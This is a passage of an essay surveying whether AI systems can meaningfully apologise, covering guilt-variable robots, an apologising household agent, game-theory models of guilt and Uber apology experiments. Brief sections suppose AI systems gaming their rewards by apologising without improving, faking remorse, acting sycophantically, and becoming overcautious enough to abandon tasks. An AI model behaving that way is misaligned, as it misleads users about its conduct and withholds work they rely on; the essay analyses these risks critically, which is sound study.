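A defender could answer that some people, such as users of the companion chatbot Replika, want the fiction for its own sake. Magnus and colleagues reply that Replika's website advertises it as "the AI companion who cares", which invites users to treat it as a real companion. They add that people mostly use general-purpose chatbots to learn about the real world.

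The argument against pretending works for chatbots that apologise to everyone, but it fails for chatbots whose apologies depend on the facts, as its proponents more or less concede. If you pretended that Gemini's apologies in the prisoner's dilemma were real, you would usually reach the right conclusion about which player had defected. Which player defected is part of the world outside the pretence, just as the patch of sky above Orion's belt is.

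Fisher suggests another use for pretending. When an AI agent causes harm on its own, it may be unclear who is responsible. Fisher proposes that developers openly present the agent as a fictional character and specify when it is responsible "according to the fiction" and when the developer, the company deploying it or the user is. This might help people keep track of who is responsible for what. But a fictional character cannot repay $130. A real person or company would have to, and the parties could specify which one in an ordinary contract, without the fiction.

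Kureha instead answers the make-believe defence by arguing that many people are not pretending, at least about responsibility. He cites research in which people judged other minds along two dimensions, experience (roughly, the capacity to feel) and agency (capacities such as self-control and moral judgement). They resisted attributing experience to robots, but not agency. So someone who accepts a robot's apology may be pretending that it feels sorry while believing that it is partly to blame. Kureha admits that the evidence is not conclusive.

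He adds that fiction can do harm even when everyone knows it is fiction. Robots may be more harmful than films because people interact with them, and because they act in the real world, where the line between fact and fiction is easier to blur.

Williams and Bayne object to Mallory's make-believe account on other grounds. Mallory treats a chatbot as a prop, like a pocket calculator but more convincing. Williams and Bayne reply that a chatbot seems closer to a human speaker in substance as well as appearance, because it has belief-like states and can explain and defend what it says.

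### Blaming a machine

If it made sense to blame a machine, one might think it also made sense for the machine to apologise. Altehenger and Menges (2024), in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, argue that we have some reason to blame AI systems, although other considerations may outweigh it. They separate this from the question of whether an AI system deserves blame. They think blaming a machine can be worthwhile if it still does enough of the useful things that blame normally does for us.

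Their main example is a self-driving car that prioritises getting its customers home quickly over pedestrians' safety. Blaming the car would not punish it, because it cannot suffer, but they do not think punishment is valuable for its own sake anyway. Blame might change the car's behaviour if engineers built it to learn from complaints, or if complaints led a human supervisor to reprogram it. Pedestrians could also protest and show one another that they take safety seriously. They could discuss what was wrong with the car's priorities even if the car took no part, much as people today discuss the wrongs of long-dead slaveholders.

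Blame also helps people manage their relationships. Altehenger and Menges use the example of the butler in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *The Remains of the Day*. His duties include drawing up the staff plan, and an employer who found his plans careless might give the job to someone else. If an AI system had the same job and neglected the plans to search for bargains online, its users would likewise stop relying on it and perhaps replace it. Altehenger and Menges count this response as a form of blame.

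It may seem odd to call replacing a faulty product blame, but even if we accept all of this, it gives little support to machine apologies. Protest and discussion work well against a machine because they require nothing of it. They work equally well against the dead, whom nobody expects to apologise. Magnus and colleagues make a similar point about receiving apologies, using an example from Smith. He thinks that apologising to his dog for neglecting it could mean something to him, but it doesn't follow that the dog could apologise to him.

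Changing behaviour and managing relationships are more promising, because for these purposes it would help to know that the machine had registered the complaint and would act differently. Such an acknowledgement would achieve part of what an apology does. But Altehenger and Menges do not claim that current systems can achieve the rest. They doubt that one can have a real moral conversation with a system that cannot explain or justify its decisions, and they say it is unclear whether language models can ask for forgiveness or be forgiven.

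They also take seriously the worry that blaming the machine will let its designer or manufacturer off too easily, and they accept that sometimes we should blame only the company. An apology from the machine could make this problem worse, because the machine would seem to be accepting the blame.

### Advice for designers

Magnus and colleagues warn designers that a chatbot which readily produces convincing apologies may mislead its users. One remedy they mention is to stop chatbots from using the word "I", which would prevent most apologies and many other statements. They do not insist on it, because first-person language may make chatbots easier to use.

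They also describe a better apologetic chatbot, which would fit its apologies to the seriousness of its mistakes, warn people not to rely on it for things it does badly, and credibly signal that it will avoid similar errors in future. They concede that such apologies would help people use chatbots more productively. They think the benefits of elaborate apologies could outweigh the risks, depending on how the technology develops and how well users understand it.

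This large concession brings them much closer to the defenders of displays than their title suggests. The two sides still disagree mostly about forgiveness. Following the philosopher Pamela Hieronymi, they hold that accepting an apology involves ratifying the offender's change of heart. A user who gets a well-designed apology from a chatbot can learn what went wrong and decide whether to keep using it. But if the chatbot has had no change of heart, the user has nothing to ratify, and going back to it is more like going back to a repaired car than forgiving a friend.

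Whatever the chatbot says, Magnus and colleagues want users to know that they are dealing with a machine and know who is responsible when it fails. By these standards, Copilot should have told the user that it had no record of the earlier conversation and could not tell whether the advice had been wrong. It could still have offered to check the topic and explained how to complain to Microsoft, which, unlike Copilot, can give refunds.

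## The view that remorse must change the machine's own behaviour

Magnus and colleagues think an apology needs a change of heart behind it, which a machine may be unable to have. A less demanding, middle position is that the machine must internally register that it did harm, and this must make it choose differently afterwards, whether or not it feels anything. If the machine apologises, the apology should report this change, so that the apology and the better behaviour have the same cause.

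Copilot's apology for the lost $130 does not meet this standard, because nothing in it suggested that Copilot would advise the next person differently. Two research groups have built simple systems that come closer. One is a simulated military robot that loses access to its weapons as its "guilt" rises, and the other is a simulated household robot that apologises and changes its priorities.

### A robot with a guilt variable

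Arkin and Ulam (2009), in *An ethical adaptor*, presented a prototype that represents guilt as a number and uses it to alter a robot's behaviour while the robot is operating. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2016) describe the design in more detail in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, and say that the robot does not experience guilt as a human might. They chose guilt over shame because guilt is about a particular act, which the agent can avoid repeating, while shame is about the agent as a whole.

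A separate component, the "ethical governor", checks each attack against the laws of war before the robot fires. In one simulation it blocked an attack on enemy soldiers at a funeral, because the cemetery counted as a protected cultural site. The governor also forecasts how much unintended damage an attack will do. After the robot fires, the adaptor compares that forecast with the damage that the robot's sensors and people on the ground report. If *d* is the actual damage of some kind, *e* the expected damage and *t* a tolerance, guilt rises when

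*d* − *e* > *t*

If the tolerance for civilian casualties is zero, one more casualty than expected is enough to raise the robot's guilt. Criticism from human operators can also raise it.

The size of the increase comes from a psychological model by Smits and De Boeck, which gives the probability *P* that a person will feel guilty: ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)) = *a*(β − θ). Here β is how strongly the situation provokes guilt, θ is how much it takes to make this person feel guilty, and *a* is a weight for the situation. Arkin and colleagues keep the right-hand side but treat it as an amount of guilt instead of a probability:

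guilt added = *a*(β − θ), where β = σ₁β₁ + σ₂β₂ + σ₃β₃ + σ₄β₄ + τ

Each of β₁ to β₄ measures one kind of harm, each σ is the weight of that harm, and τ comes from the operators. The factor *a* is 1 for a mission of low military importance, 0.75 for a medium one and 0.5 for a high one. In the simulations, the weights were as follows:

| Harm | Weight |
|---|---|
| Casualties on the robot's own side | Infinite |
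| Civilian casualties | 1 |
| Civilian casualties beyond what the target's importance allows | 50 |
| Damage to civilian buildings beyond what the target's importance allows | 25 |

The adaptor adds each increase to a running total, which can only go up during a mission. The robot's weapons fall into classes by destructive power, and each class has its own threshold, with the lowest for the most destructive weapons. When the total passes a threshold, the adaptor switches off that class. At the maximum of 100, it switches off every weapon, and the robot can then only do jobs such as reconnaissance. Weapons stay off until people review the mission after it ends, unless an operator overrides the adaptor and accepts responsibility.

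In one simulation, a robot helicopter carried guided bombs, missiles and a chain gun on a mission of medium importance. It bombed an enemy unit, expecting no civilian harm, but ground forces found that two civilians had died, and a nearby building was badly damaged. The adaptor counted one step of underestimated casualties and one of underestimated building damage, and calculated

0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75

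The helicopter's guilt level was now high enough to switch off its bombs, so it had to attack its next target with missiles. More civilians died. Its guilt level then reached 100, which switched off all its weapons.

Of the 57.75 points, only 1.5 came from the two deaths themselves. The rest were added because the harm exceeded what the robot had predicted and what the target could justify. Arkin and colleagues stress that the weights are arbitrary placeholders, so it would be unfair to read a moral theory into them. But they also say that guilt should arise only from unintended effects, and they built the system that way. Some of the clearest cases of remorse are over things a person did on purpose and fully foresaw, so the adaptor's guilt is closer to regret over a bad forecast than to remorse.

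The adaptor also doesn't improve the forecasts. Arkin and colleagues planned a review after each mission that could add new prohibitions, but they had not built it. The robot changes its conduct, as the middle position demands, but it doesn't apologise to anyone or otherwise display remorse.

### Three errors and a fourth choice

The same rule could work in a chatbot that gives advice about prices. Suppose the chatbot can answer from memory, look the price up, or send the user to a human. By default, it answers from memory because that is fastest. Every time a user loses more money than the chatbot predicted, it adds half of the excess to its guilt variable. If guilt passes 100, the rule stops it from answering from memory.

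| Error | Expected loss | Actual loss | Guilt added | Total guilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $10 | $50 | 20 | 20 |
| Second | $10 | $70 | 30 | 50 |
| Third | $10 | $130 | 60 | 110 |

When a fourth user asks about a price, the chatbot looks it up. It still ranks answering from memory higher, but its guilt total now rules that option out. If the $130 error had been its only one, the total would have been 60 and the chatbot would have answered from memory as usual. The total therefore lets earlier harm affect a later choice.

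After the third error, the chatbot could truthfully say, "I have given three wrong prices, so I will now look prices up before I answer." Anyone could test this promise by asking for another price. The promise would have been false after the first error, when an honest apology could only have admitted the mistake.

The example also has a loophole. If the chatbot came to expect a loss of $130 every time, further losses of $130 would add nothing to its guilt. Arkin's robot has some protection against this because its governor takes the expected damage into account before the robot fires, so higher expected damage should make the robot less likely to fire. A chatbot would need a similar check on expected losses before it acts.

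### A household robot that apologises

In *AI apology*, Harland, Dazeley and colleagues (2023) present Act-Assess-Apologise, which they describe as the first framework for an AI agent that works out for itself when to apologise. After acting, the agent observes the user's reaction and assesses whether its own recent actions could have caused it. If the user is upset and the agent finds itself at fault, it apologises and changes its priorities before acting again.

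They tested this with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most numerical reward. Their agent receives a separate score for each of several objectives. Its main job is to collect some rubbish in a simulated living room and return home. It earns 50 points for finishing and loses 1 for each step. It also loses 50 points on a second score if it leaves the table out of place, and 50 on a third if it runs over the cat's tail. The researchers designed two layouts of the room in which the agent cannot do the job without causing one of these harms.

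The agent has a threshold, *T*, for each objective. When choosing between actions, it first caps the score it expects on each objective, *U*, at that threshold, giving min(*U*, *T*). It compares the actions on their capped scores for the rubbish, then the table, then the cat. It compares the full scores only if the actions tie on all three.

Suppose a quick route earns 47 points for the rubbish but runs over the cat's tail, and a slow route earns 35 and spares the cat but displaces the table. The threshold for the rubbish is 35, so both routes meet it. If the thresholds for the table and the cat are both −50, the worst possible score, both routes meet those too, and the agent takes the quick route because it earns more points for the rubbish. If the cat's threshold rises to 0, the quick route no longer meets it and the agent takes the slow one.

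An apology changes these thresholds. When the user becomes upset, the agent looks for an objective that has just gone wrong. If the problem is the cat's tail, the agent fills in a template that acknowledges the harm, explains the cause and says what it will now prioritise. It then gives the cat priority, while keeping any priorities it set in earlier apologies. The agent learned the different ways of behaving during training, so the apology only switches between them and requires no relearning. If the agent has to apologise again for something it has already prioritised, it says that it cannot improve further.

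Harland and colleagues trained ten agents and tested each with simulated users who cared about the table, the cat, both or neither. They started the agents from eight different threshold settings and compared ten rounds before the apologies with ten rounds afterwards. They switched off apologising in both sets, so the later rounds show whether the new behaviour lasted.

The best results came from the layout where the cat was harder to avoid, with a user who cared only about the cat. In six of the eight starting settings, the agents went from running over the cat's tail every time to never doing so, and moved the table instead, which this user didn't mind. Each of the ten agents apologised once in each of those settings. When the user cared about only one objective, the improvement on it was statistically significant in both layouts.

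When a user minded about both the table and the cat, the agents in the same layout apologised in every round, 800 times altogether, but kept running over the cat's tail. They identified the problem correctly in about 99% of cases but had not learned how to avoid both harms. With one starting setting, the agents had spared the cat before the apologies, but afterwards they spared the table and ran over the cat's tail every time.

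### Very few apologising machines change

*AI Apology* (Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 85 articles about apologising machines from 2020 to 2023. Sixty-six reported research with human participants. Only two were technical works, and one of those was the paper on the household robot.

According to the review, a machine that apologises on its own initiative must detect the offence, work out whether it was at fault, explain the cause and adapt. The military robot does all of these except explain. Most of the apologies that researchers have tested on people were only scripted, so those experiments can show how people respond to a promise but not whether the machine would keep it.

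Harland and colleagues found no study with human participants that directly tested the effect of a machine changing its behaviour after an apology. Fratczak and colleagues came close by accident when they programmed an industrial robot to ask people it had collided with whether they were okay, and to work more slowly if they said no. Everybody said yes, so the robot never slowed down.

Other researchers have tested promises that the machine then broke. Albayram and colleagues compared "I promise to do better next time" with "I cannot do better than this". The promise raised trust more at first, but trust fell substantially when the machine failed to improve. Harland and colleagues call a promise empty if the machine has no means of keeping it, and note that none of the promises in these studies included an explanation of how the machine would change.

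Researchers have continued to develop the underlying method. Harland, Vamplew and colleagues (2024) use it in *Adaptive Alignment* to adjust an agent to different people's preferences. CSIRO's *AI Apology*, a project page from Australia's national science agency, describes Harland's plan to build and evaluate an apology component for robots. AIhub's *IJCAI2025 distinguished paper combining MORL with restraining bolts to learn normative behaviour* (2025) reports on a prize-winning use of multi-objective learning to teach agents to follow norms. None of this work tests whether people are right to trust a machine more after it has apologised and changed.

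### Misjudged harm

A guilt variable is only as accurate as the machine's assessment of what it has done. The helicopter's guilt rose partly because ground forces found the two dead civilians. If no ground forces had been there and the helicopter's own sensors had missed the bodies, its guilt would have been lower and it might have kept its bombs.

The household robot relies on the user's mood, which Harland and colleagues let it read perfectly in their simulation. Nothing except the agent's own actions ever upset the simulated user, whereas a real person might get bad news by phone just as the robot bumps into the table. Even in these ideal conditions, the agent's accuracy was sometimes poor. In the layout where the table was harder to spare, with a user who minded only about the cat, accuracy was between 8% and 29% in the settings where the agents apologised at all. Harland and colleagues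 attribute this to noisier results from training in that layout.

They suggest that the agent could ask the user whether an apology is due, and could take account of the times when the table was out of place and the user did not mind. Both remedies would help it recognise coincidences, but neither would help with dishonest complaints or unnoticed harm. An agent that changed its priorities after every complaint would be sycophantic in its actions as well as its words.

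The agent can also apologise only for harms that its designers thought of, because they have to define a separate objective for everything that might upset the user. If this robot woke someone by collecting rubbish at three in the morning, it would not apologise, because none of its objectives covers waking people.

### Too much guilt

The military robot's guilt never falls during a mission, so a long enough run of accidents will disarm it completely. Arkin and colleagues think this is better than having no such mechanism, because they want a robot that can "throw down one's arms" when events take an unexpected turn.

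That policy is reasonable for a weapon, although soldiers depending on the helicopter might object. It is less reasonable for a robot that people need. In *Moral Emotions for Robots*, Arkin hopes to extend the approach to other moral emotions, including remorse, for robots that look after children or old people. But if a care robot refused to carry trays after dropping a few, the person it looks after would miss meals.

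Similarly, in the living-room layout where the table was harder to leave in place, the agents often gave up on the rubbish when the user minded about the table. From four of the eight starting settings, they left the table in place 70 to 90 percentage points more often after apologising, but finished the job 70 points less often. During training, some agents had learned to protect the table by repeating a pointless action for 1,000 steps. Harland and colleagues consider giving up desirable if the harm would be serious, but displacing a table is hardly serious harm.

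One remedy is to let guilt fall once the machine has repaired the harm. Arkin and colleagues mention a psychological model in which guilt makes people less willing to deal with the person they wronged until they have a chance to make amends, and more willing after that. A machine could work the same way, provided its guilt fell because of a repair and not just because time had passed. Having a safer way to do the same job also helps. The chatbot in the numerical example can still look prices up, so its guilt does not paralyse it.

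### Learning only the outward signs

A good apology might calm people down as effectively as better behaviour does. A machine whose rewards depended on the user's mood could then learn to apologise well for running over the cat's tail without learning to avoid it.

Harland and colleagues' agent cannot learn this, because it stops learning before it starts apologising and its apologies earn it no reward. It also apologises at most once per round. Its designers chose this setup, and a company that trained a robot on customer satisfaction could easily choose differently. The military robot could develop a related problem. Arkin and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning might one day set some of its guilt parameters. If the robot's rewards depended on completing missions, it might learn settings that kept its guilt low.

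Defenders of the middle position can reply that a machine's guilt is easier to inspect than a person's. An engineer can read the variable that represents guilt, check that the apology matches it, and then give the machine the same choice again. This works only if the engineer knows where to find that variable. Nobody writes one into an ordinary language model, so the only practical way to find out whether such a model behaves better after apologising is to test it.

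### Whether the mechanism amounts to values

Genuine values have to guide conduct even when nobody is watching. The military robot does fairly well on this, because it assesses the damage every time it fires, whether or not anyone has complained. The household robot also does better than one might expect, since it kept its new behaviour after the researchers switched off the apology system.

Both robots do worse at extending their good conduct to new situations. The military robot responds to a few kinds of damage by switching off weapons, which makes it only slightly more versatile than a door lock. A person who felt remorse for hurting a cat would probably be more careful around dogs too, but the household robot has learned about one cat in one room and would need a new objective if somebody bought a dog.

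The robot's concern for the cat also depends entirely on the user. When the user minded only about the table, in the layout where the cat was harder to avoid, the agents usually ran over the cat's tail in every round and never apologised. Their most stable disposition was to avoid upsetting whoever was in the room. This could count as a value, but it differs from caring about cats. Few people would trust a house-sitter who had the same value and was gentle with the cat only if its owner minded.

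This suggests a better design, in which harm to the victim raises the guilt variable whether or not the user objects. The military robot already works this way for civilian casualties, although its operators can override it and the guilt variable counts for less on important missions. People also excuse harm done in a good cause, and we don't usually conclude that they have no values. But we expect their values to limit which causes they accept. Nothing in the adaptor can do that, because someone else enters the number for the mission's importance.

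## Whether an apology that costs nothing can keep cooperation going

When a household robot apologised for running over a cat's tail, it also changed its priorities, but its user could not see the change. People often have only an unfamiliar machine's apology to go on when they decide whether to trust it again.

Suppose that 200 machines have just made a mistake, and that half of them will do better next time. Apologies come from 90 of the 100 that will improve and 20 of the 100 that won't. A machine that apologises therefore has an 82% chance of improving (90 of 110), up from 50%, while a silent one has an 11% chance (10 of 90). But if all 200 apologise, the chance stays at 50%, however moving the apologies are.

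The share of machines that were going to improve anyway also matters. If it were only one in ten, the same rates of apologising (90% among machines that will improve and 20% among the rest) would mean that an apology raises the estimated chance of improvement from 10% to just 33%.

Nothing in this example keeps the 20% low. If an apology is free and wins back trust, even those who will do the same thing again gain by apologising. A costly signal avoids this problem because an insincere sender would lose more than they gain by sending it.

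### A cost that only reformers will pay

In the usual prisoner's dilemma, each player earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, he earns 5 and the other earns 0. Suppose one player has just defected and ten rounds remain. If the other player doesn't forgive him, both defect from then on and he earns 10. A reformer who is forgiven cooperates and earns 30, a gain of 20. A faker who is forgiven defects at once, earning 5 in that round and 1 in each of the other nine. His total is 14, a gain of 4.

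An apology that costs between 4 and 20 points is therefore worth making for the reformer but not for the faker. With *n* rounds left, the condition is

4 < cost < 2*n*

With one or two rounds left, no cost satisfies it.

O'Connor (2016), in *Guilt, Games, and Evolution*, gives the example of Bob, who works in a cupcake factory for one cupcake a day and steals an extra one. To keep his job, he offers to clean the whole factory. That would be far too much work for one cupcake if he meant to steal again tomorrow, but it is worth doing for a cupcake every day until he retires.

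A cost does not stop a patient faker, though. Someone who cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the tenth earns 32 points, more than the reformer. The betrayed player still gets 27 instead of 10, so patient faking matters mainly when the final betrayal is large.

The injured player also risks little by forgiving. With ten rounds left, she loses 1 point if she forgives a faker and gains 20 if she forgives a reformer, so she should forgive if the chance of reform is above 1 in 21, or about 5%. If the chance is 50%, she should forgive even without an apology. But if everybody reasons this way, fakers gain, and more players may start faking until forgiving is no longer safe.

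### Who pays when a machine apologises

Bob makes amends by cleaning the factory, and he also decides whether to steal again. With a machine, whoever has to make amends may not control what happens next.

In Science News' *Can AI 'feel' guilt?*, the philosopher Sarita Rosenstock says of present-day chatbots that "it's basically free for it to say I'm sorry". She asks what could count as a verifiable cost for an AI, apart from real money. A long handwritten apology is believable partly because it took an evening to write. Length can't serve as that cost for a chatbot, which can write an equally long apology in seconds, probably less time than the user needs to read it.

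Refunding the $130 that Copilot's user complained about would have cost Microsoft money. That would have been some evidence about the company, because a firm that pays for bad advice has a reason to reduce it. The user would have learned nothing about Copilot's own dispositions, but might not mind, since Microsoft decides how Copilot will behave next year. However, Copilot could not check such complaints, and refunding everyone who complained would soon attract people who had lost nothing.

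An operator can also take something away from the machine, as Arkin's adaptor took away the helicopter's bombs. But the loss falls mostly on the soldiers who rely on the helicopter.

### Agents that punish themselves

Simulated agents have scores, so they can lose points themselves, and other agents copy the strategies that score well. Pereira, Lenaerts and colleagues (2017) used a population of such agents in *Social Manifestation of Guilt Leads to Stable Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* to find out when guilt can survive.

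Each agent has a counter that starts at 0 and rises by 1 whenever the agent does something it treats as wrong. When the counter reaches the agent's threshold, *G*, the agent can accept a guilt cost, γ, to lower the counter by 1. This cost represents an apology or self-punishment, and the other player gets nothing from it.

The agents play a prisoner's dilemma for ten rounds. In the main example, both get 1 point a round if they cooperate and 0 if they defect, while a defector takes 2 from a round with a cooperator, who loses 1. In plain words, the important strategies are:

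- **Cooperators** always cooperate.
- **Defectors** always defect and never pay for it.
- **Fakers** always defect and pay γ each time, but don't change.
- **Reformers** defect in the first round, pay γ once, and then cooperate.

Each of the 100 agents can meet any other. An agent with an average score of *f*₁ copies another with an average of *f*₂ with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(*f*₁ − *f*₂)), so it has a 73% chance of copying one whose average is 1 point higher. Agents also occasionally switch strategy at random.

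In the first version of the model, reformers feel guilty whatever the other player does. Defectors took over at every guilt cost, because a reformer that meets a defector starts cooperating in the second round and the defector exploits it in all nine remaining rounds.

In the second version, guilt is social. An agent pays and reforms only if the other player cooperated, or defected and then paid too. Reformers therefore go on defecting against defectors and lose nothing to them. The payoffs in the model imply the following totals for ten rounds against a reformer:

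| Strategy | Total | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1.1 | γ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reformer | 9 − γ | 8.5 | 7.9 | 4 |
| Faker | 18 − 10γ | 13 | 7 | −32 |
| Cooperator | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Defector | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When guilt is cheap, a faker earns more from reformers than they earn from each other, and fakers invade. This stops once γ is above 1. At 9, paying for guilt would use up everything that two reformers gain by cooperating. If *c* is what cooperating costs a player, *b* is what it gives the other player, and Ω is the number of rounds, reformers have the advantage over both fakers and defectors when

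*c* < γ < (Ω − 1)(*b* − *c*)

Here *b* is 2 and *c* is 1, so γ has to lie between 1 and 9, but reformers were the most common strategy only between about 1 and 1.5. The table suggests that this is because plain cooperators do better among reformers than the reformers do when γ is above 1, since guilt never lowers their payoff. Cooperators can then replace the reformers, and defectors exploit the cooperators. When *b* was 4, reformers stayed the most common up to a guilt cost of about 5.

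Even a population of only reformers cooperates in just nine rounds out of ten, because reformers always start by defecting. A higher threshold delays cooperation further. With *G* = 5, reformers defect six times before cooperating, and the upper limit on γ falls from 9 to 4.

Social guilt of this kind looks more like reciprocity than remorse. People who are sorry for hurting someone are usually sorry whether or not the victim is sorry for anything. A care robot built on this rule might stop making amends to a patient who was rude to it.

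The rule also depends on recognising guilt in the other player. Pereira, Lenaerts and colleagues suggest in *Evolutionary Game Theory Modelling of Guilt* that an agent might look for signs such as frowning or avoiding eye contact. A robot can frown without giving anything up, so these signs would not protect people from one that fakes guilt.

### When checking for guilt has a price

Finding out whether someone else is sorry takes effort. In *The evolutionary advantage of guilt*, Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han (2025) modelled this effort as a payoff deduction, γₛ, and let agents that check (social guilt) compete with agents that don't (non-social guilt). The six strategies were cooperators, defectors, and social and non-social versions of both fakers and reformers.

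When any agent could meet any other, the population tended to go round in a circle. Where most agents are social reformers, nearly everyone is sorry after defecting, so checking wastes points and non-social reformers replace them. Defectors then exploit the non-social reformers, and social reformers can return because defectors can't exploit them. Non-social guilt never established itself. Social guilt did, if checking was cheap enough. For social reformers to have the advantage over defectors,

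γ + (Ω + 1)γₛ < (Ω − 1)(*b* − *c*)

With ten rounds, *b* = 2 and *c* = 1, this becomes γ + 11γₛ < 9. If γ is 1.1, checking has to cost less than about 0.72.

The results were better when agents met only their neighbours. On a grid of 900 agents, each with four neighbours, social reformers dominated for guilt costs from about 1 to 8 if checking was free or cost 0.1 (with *b* = 2). Cimpeanu and colleagues also tried scale-free networks of 1,000 agents, in which a few agents have many connections and most have few. Non-social guilt became common in these networks with *b* = 4, and cooperation was higher than on the grid. Guilty agents clustered and had fewer defectors as neighbours.

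This is not all due to guilt, because networks help cooperators even without it. On the grid with *b* = 4, plain cooperators, who never feel guilty, dominated over a wide range of costs.

### Apologies that are hard to fake

Requiring apologisers to give something up is less necessary if people can tell real guilt from fake. *When It's Good to Feel Bad* (Rosenstock and O'Connor, 2018) combines both defences against fake apologies in a model where players sometimes defect by accident. Each round, a player has a 1% chance of doing the opposite of what it intended. Mutual cooperation earns each player 2 points and mutual defection earns each 1. If only one player defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. After each round there is a 95% chance of another, so a game lasts 20 rounds on average.

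Guilt-prone players cooperate until the other player defects, and from then on they defect unless they get an apology. They apologise when they defect by accident. Fakers always defect and always apologise, and each fake apology has some chance of working.

Rosenstock and O'Connor ran 10,000 simulations from different starting mixtures of players and counted how often guilt-prone players took over. When fake apologies worked 95% of the time, guilt-prone players took over most often if they lost 0.4 points by apologising, a fifth of what a player earns from one round of mutual cooperation. When fake apologies worked 90% of the time, the best deduction was 0.2 points. When they worked less often than that, any deduction only made it harder for guilt to spread.

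Fakers never last in this model. If they take over, they have nobody left to fool, and plain defectors do better because apologising lowers the fakers' payoff. Defection, however, is always stable, so a few guilt-prone players can't invade a population of defectors.

O'Connor notes that human guilt is at least somewhat easy to fake because it has no standard facial expression or posture. A chatbot's written apology is even easier to fake, because a system that will improve and one that won't can produce the same sentence. By this reasoning, chatbots' apologies need to carry a higher cost than people's do, or there needs to be another way to detect fakes. An engineer who can read a robot's guilt variable can detect them that way, but most users can't.

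### Promises that make the next failure expensive

An apology that costs nothing when it is made can still carry a cost later. In a 2013 model by Han and colleagues, which Pereira and colleagues describe, players agree to cooperate before the game starts. Anyone who breaks the agreement owes compensation unless they apologise, and an apology also gives the other player something. In the usual prisoner's dilemma, a player gets 3 points when both cooperate and 5 for defecting against a cooperator, so compensation of more than 2 points removes the temptation to defect in a single round. But someone has to be able to collect the compensation, and a customer can collect it from a company but not from a chatbot.

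The economist Benjamin Ho developed another version of the theory in a 2012 paper and tested it with a trust game, in which one player decides whether to entrust money to another. Halperin, Ho and colleagues (2019), in *Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies*, apply the theory to companies. In their model, a customer who has had bad service can't tell whether the company is bad or was unlucky. The company apologises if the profit from a loyal customer, multiplied by how much the apology raises the chance of keeping her, is more than the apology costs.

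Suppose an apology raises the chance that a customer stays by 10 percentage points. A good company expects $100 of future profit from her, but a bad one expects only $30, because she will soon find out how bad it is and leave. The apology is therefore worth $10 to the good company and $3 to the bad one. If the apology has to come with a $5 coupon, only the good company gains by making it.

A free apology can also keep cooperation going if the customer treats it as a promise not to fail again. If a company apologises, she forgives it but leaves the next time it fails. If it stays silent, she judges it only by its record. A good company can risk apologising because it seldom fails, while a bad one is safer staying silent.

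Halperin and colleagues point out that if only good companies apologise, a customer who receives an apology knows the company is good, so she has no reason to carry out her threat to leave when it fails again. They suggest that emotions may keep the threat credible. The threat also depends on having an alternative, which an employee may not have if her firm has bought one chatbot for everybody.

### What simulated agents can show

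Rosenstock and O'Connor find that guilt is more likely to spread if people interact for a long time or if guilt is hard to fake. Models are useful for reaching conditional conclusions like this. They can also be used to refute plausible claims, such as the claim that guilt always helps cooperation. In the first version of Pereira and colleagues' model, guilt only made the agents who felt it easy to exploit.

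These models can't show that people or chatbots meet the conditions. The agents detect each other's payments without error, whereas users usually can't see what an apology cost or whether anything has changed. In the models of Pereira and of Cimpeanu, every defection is deliberate, but a chatbot that gives bad advice has usually made a mistake, and being willing to reform won't help if it lacks the skill.

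Strategies also spread differently. Simulated agents copy neighbours with higher scores, while developers decide how a chatbot behaves. But companies copy each other's successful products, so something similar might happen in a market. The score there would presumably be revenue, so an apology that keeps customers without improving the product could score very well.

Science News adds that the 2025 simulations modelled only whether guilt could survive and spread, not how it might first appear. Although the agents' guilt is only a rule about points, in the models people and machines are the same kind of player. In reality, one chatbot deals with millions of people, each of whom has very little power to punish it.

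### Apologies for late rides

According to Halperin and colleagues, laboratory studies by Ohtsubo and colleagues and by De Cremer and colleagues found that costly apologies between people can work better than cheap ones. Halperin's team ran a much larger experiment with the taxi-hailing company Uber and measured what customers spent. The experiment also comes close to testing machine apologies, since the apology emails went out automatically.

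In 2017, about 1.5 million riders in six of Uber's largest markets took a trip whose delay was among the longest 5% in their city, usually 10 to 15 minutes or more beyond the original estimate. Such a trip normally cut a rider's later spending by 5–10%. An hour later, riders received one of seven emails or none. Three emails contained only an apology, three contained the same apologies with a $5 coupon, and one contained only the coupon.

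The basic apology admitted that the delay was "not ok". Another version promised improvement ("we're working hard to give you arrival times that you can count on"). The third admitted that the bad estimate was "our fault", which makes it the closest of the three to a full apology, though none of them used the word "sorry".

The researchers compared spending with that of riders who got no email, after subtracting the value of any coupons and adjusting for differences between riders:

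| Email | After 7 days | After 84 days |
|---|---|---|
| Basic apology | +0.7% | −0.9% |
| Promise | −0.2% | −1.4% |
| Admission of fault | +0.6% | −0.6% |
| Coupon only | +1.5% | +0.8% |
| Basic apology and coupon | +1.5% | +0.9% |
| Promise and coupon | +0.8% | −0.6% |
| Admission of fault and coupon | +1.3% | +1.1% |

The effects are small, with standard errors of 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points, so differences between wordings are not reliable, but the broader pattern is clearer. An apology alone had no detectable benefit in the first week, and the pooled effect of the three apologies had become significantly negative by day 84. The coupon helped about as much without an apology as with one. Even the best emails recovered only 1.5% of spending, while a late ride lost Uber 5–10%.

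The wording may have made so little difference because only about 30% of riders opened emails like these.

The coupon might have worked because people like discounts. To test this, Halperin and colleagues compared it with $5 coupons that Uber had sent at random times to riders who also had a late trip that year. The random coupons reduced net spending by 8.3%. That suggests a coupon works better after a failure, though the comparison is imperfect because riders could use the random coupons several times in a week, and each use reduced their net spending. Cohen and colleagues' 2018 study of a rival company, Via, is better evidence. There too, $5 after a bad ride increased net spending, while $5 at a random time and an apology without money made no significant difference. However, Via's apologies worked for late pickups but not for late arrivals.

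Abeler and colleagues found that a cheap apology was more effective than an offer of money at persuading an online auction seller's unhappy customers to change their ratings. Halperin and colleagues suggest that customers lose almost nothing by changing a rating, and that offering money for a better one may look like a bribe.

### The third apology

Some of the Uber riders who had received the promise had a second late trip in the following weeks, and some had a third. Each time, the researchers sent a new apology to half of them. The first apology with a coupon had raised spending by about 2% in the short term, but the second made no significant difference. Among riders with three late trips, those who got a third apology with a coupon spent significantly less than those who had received only two apologies.

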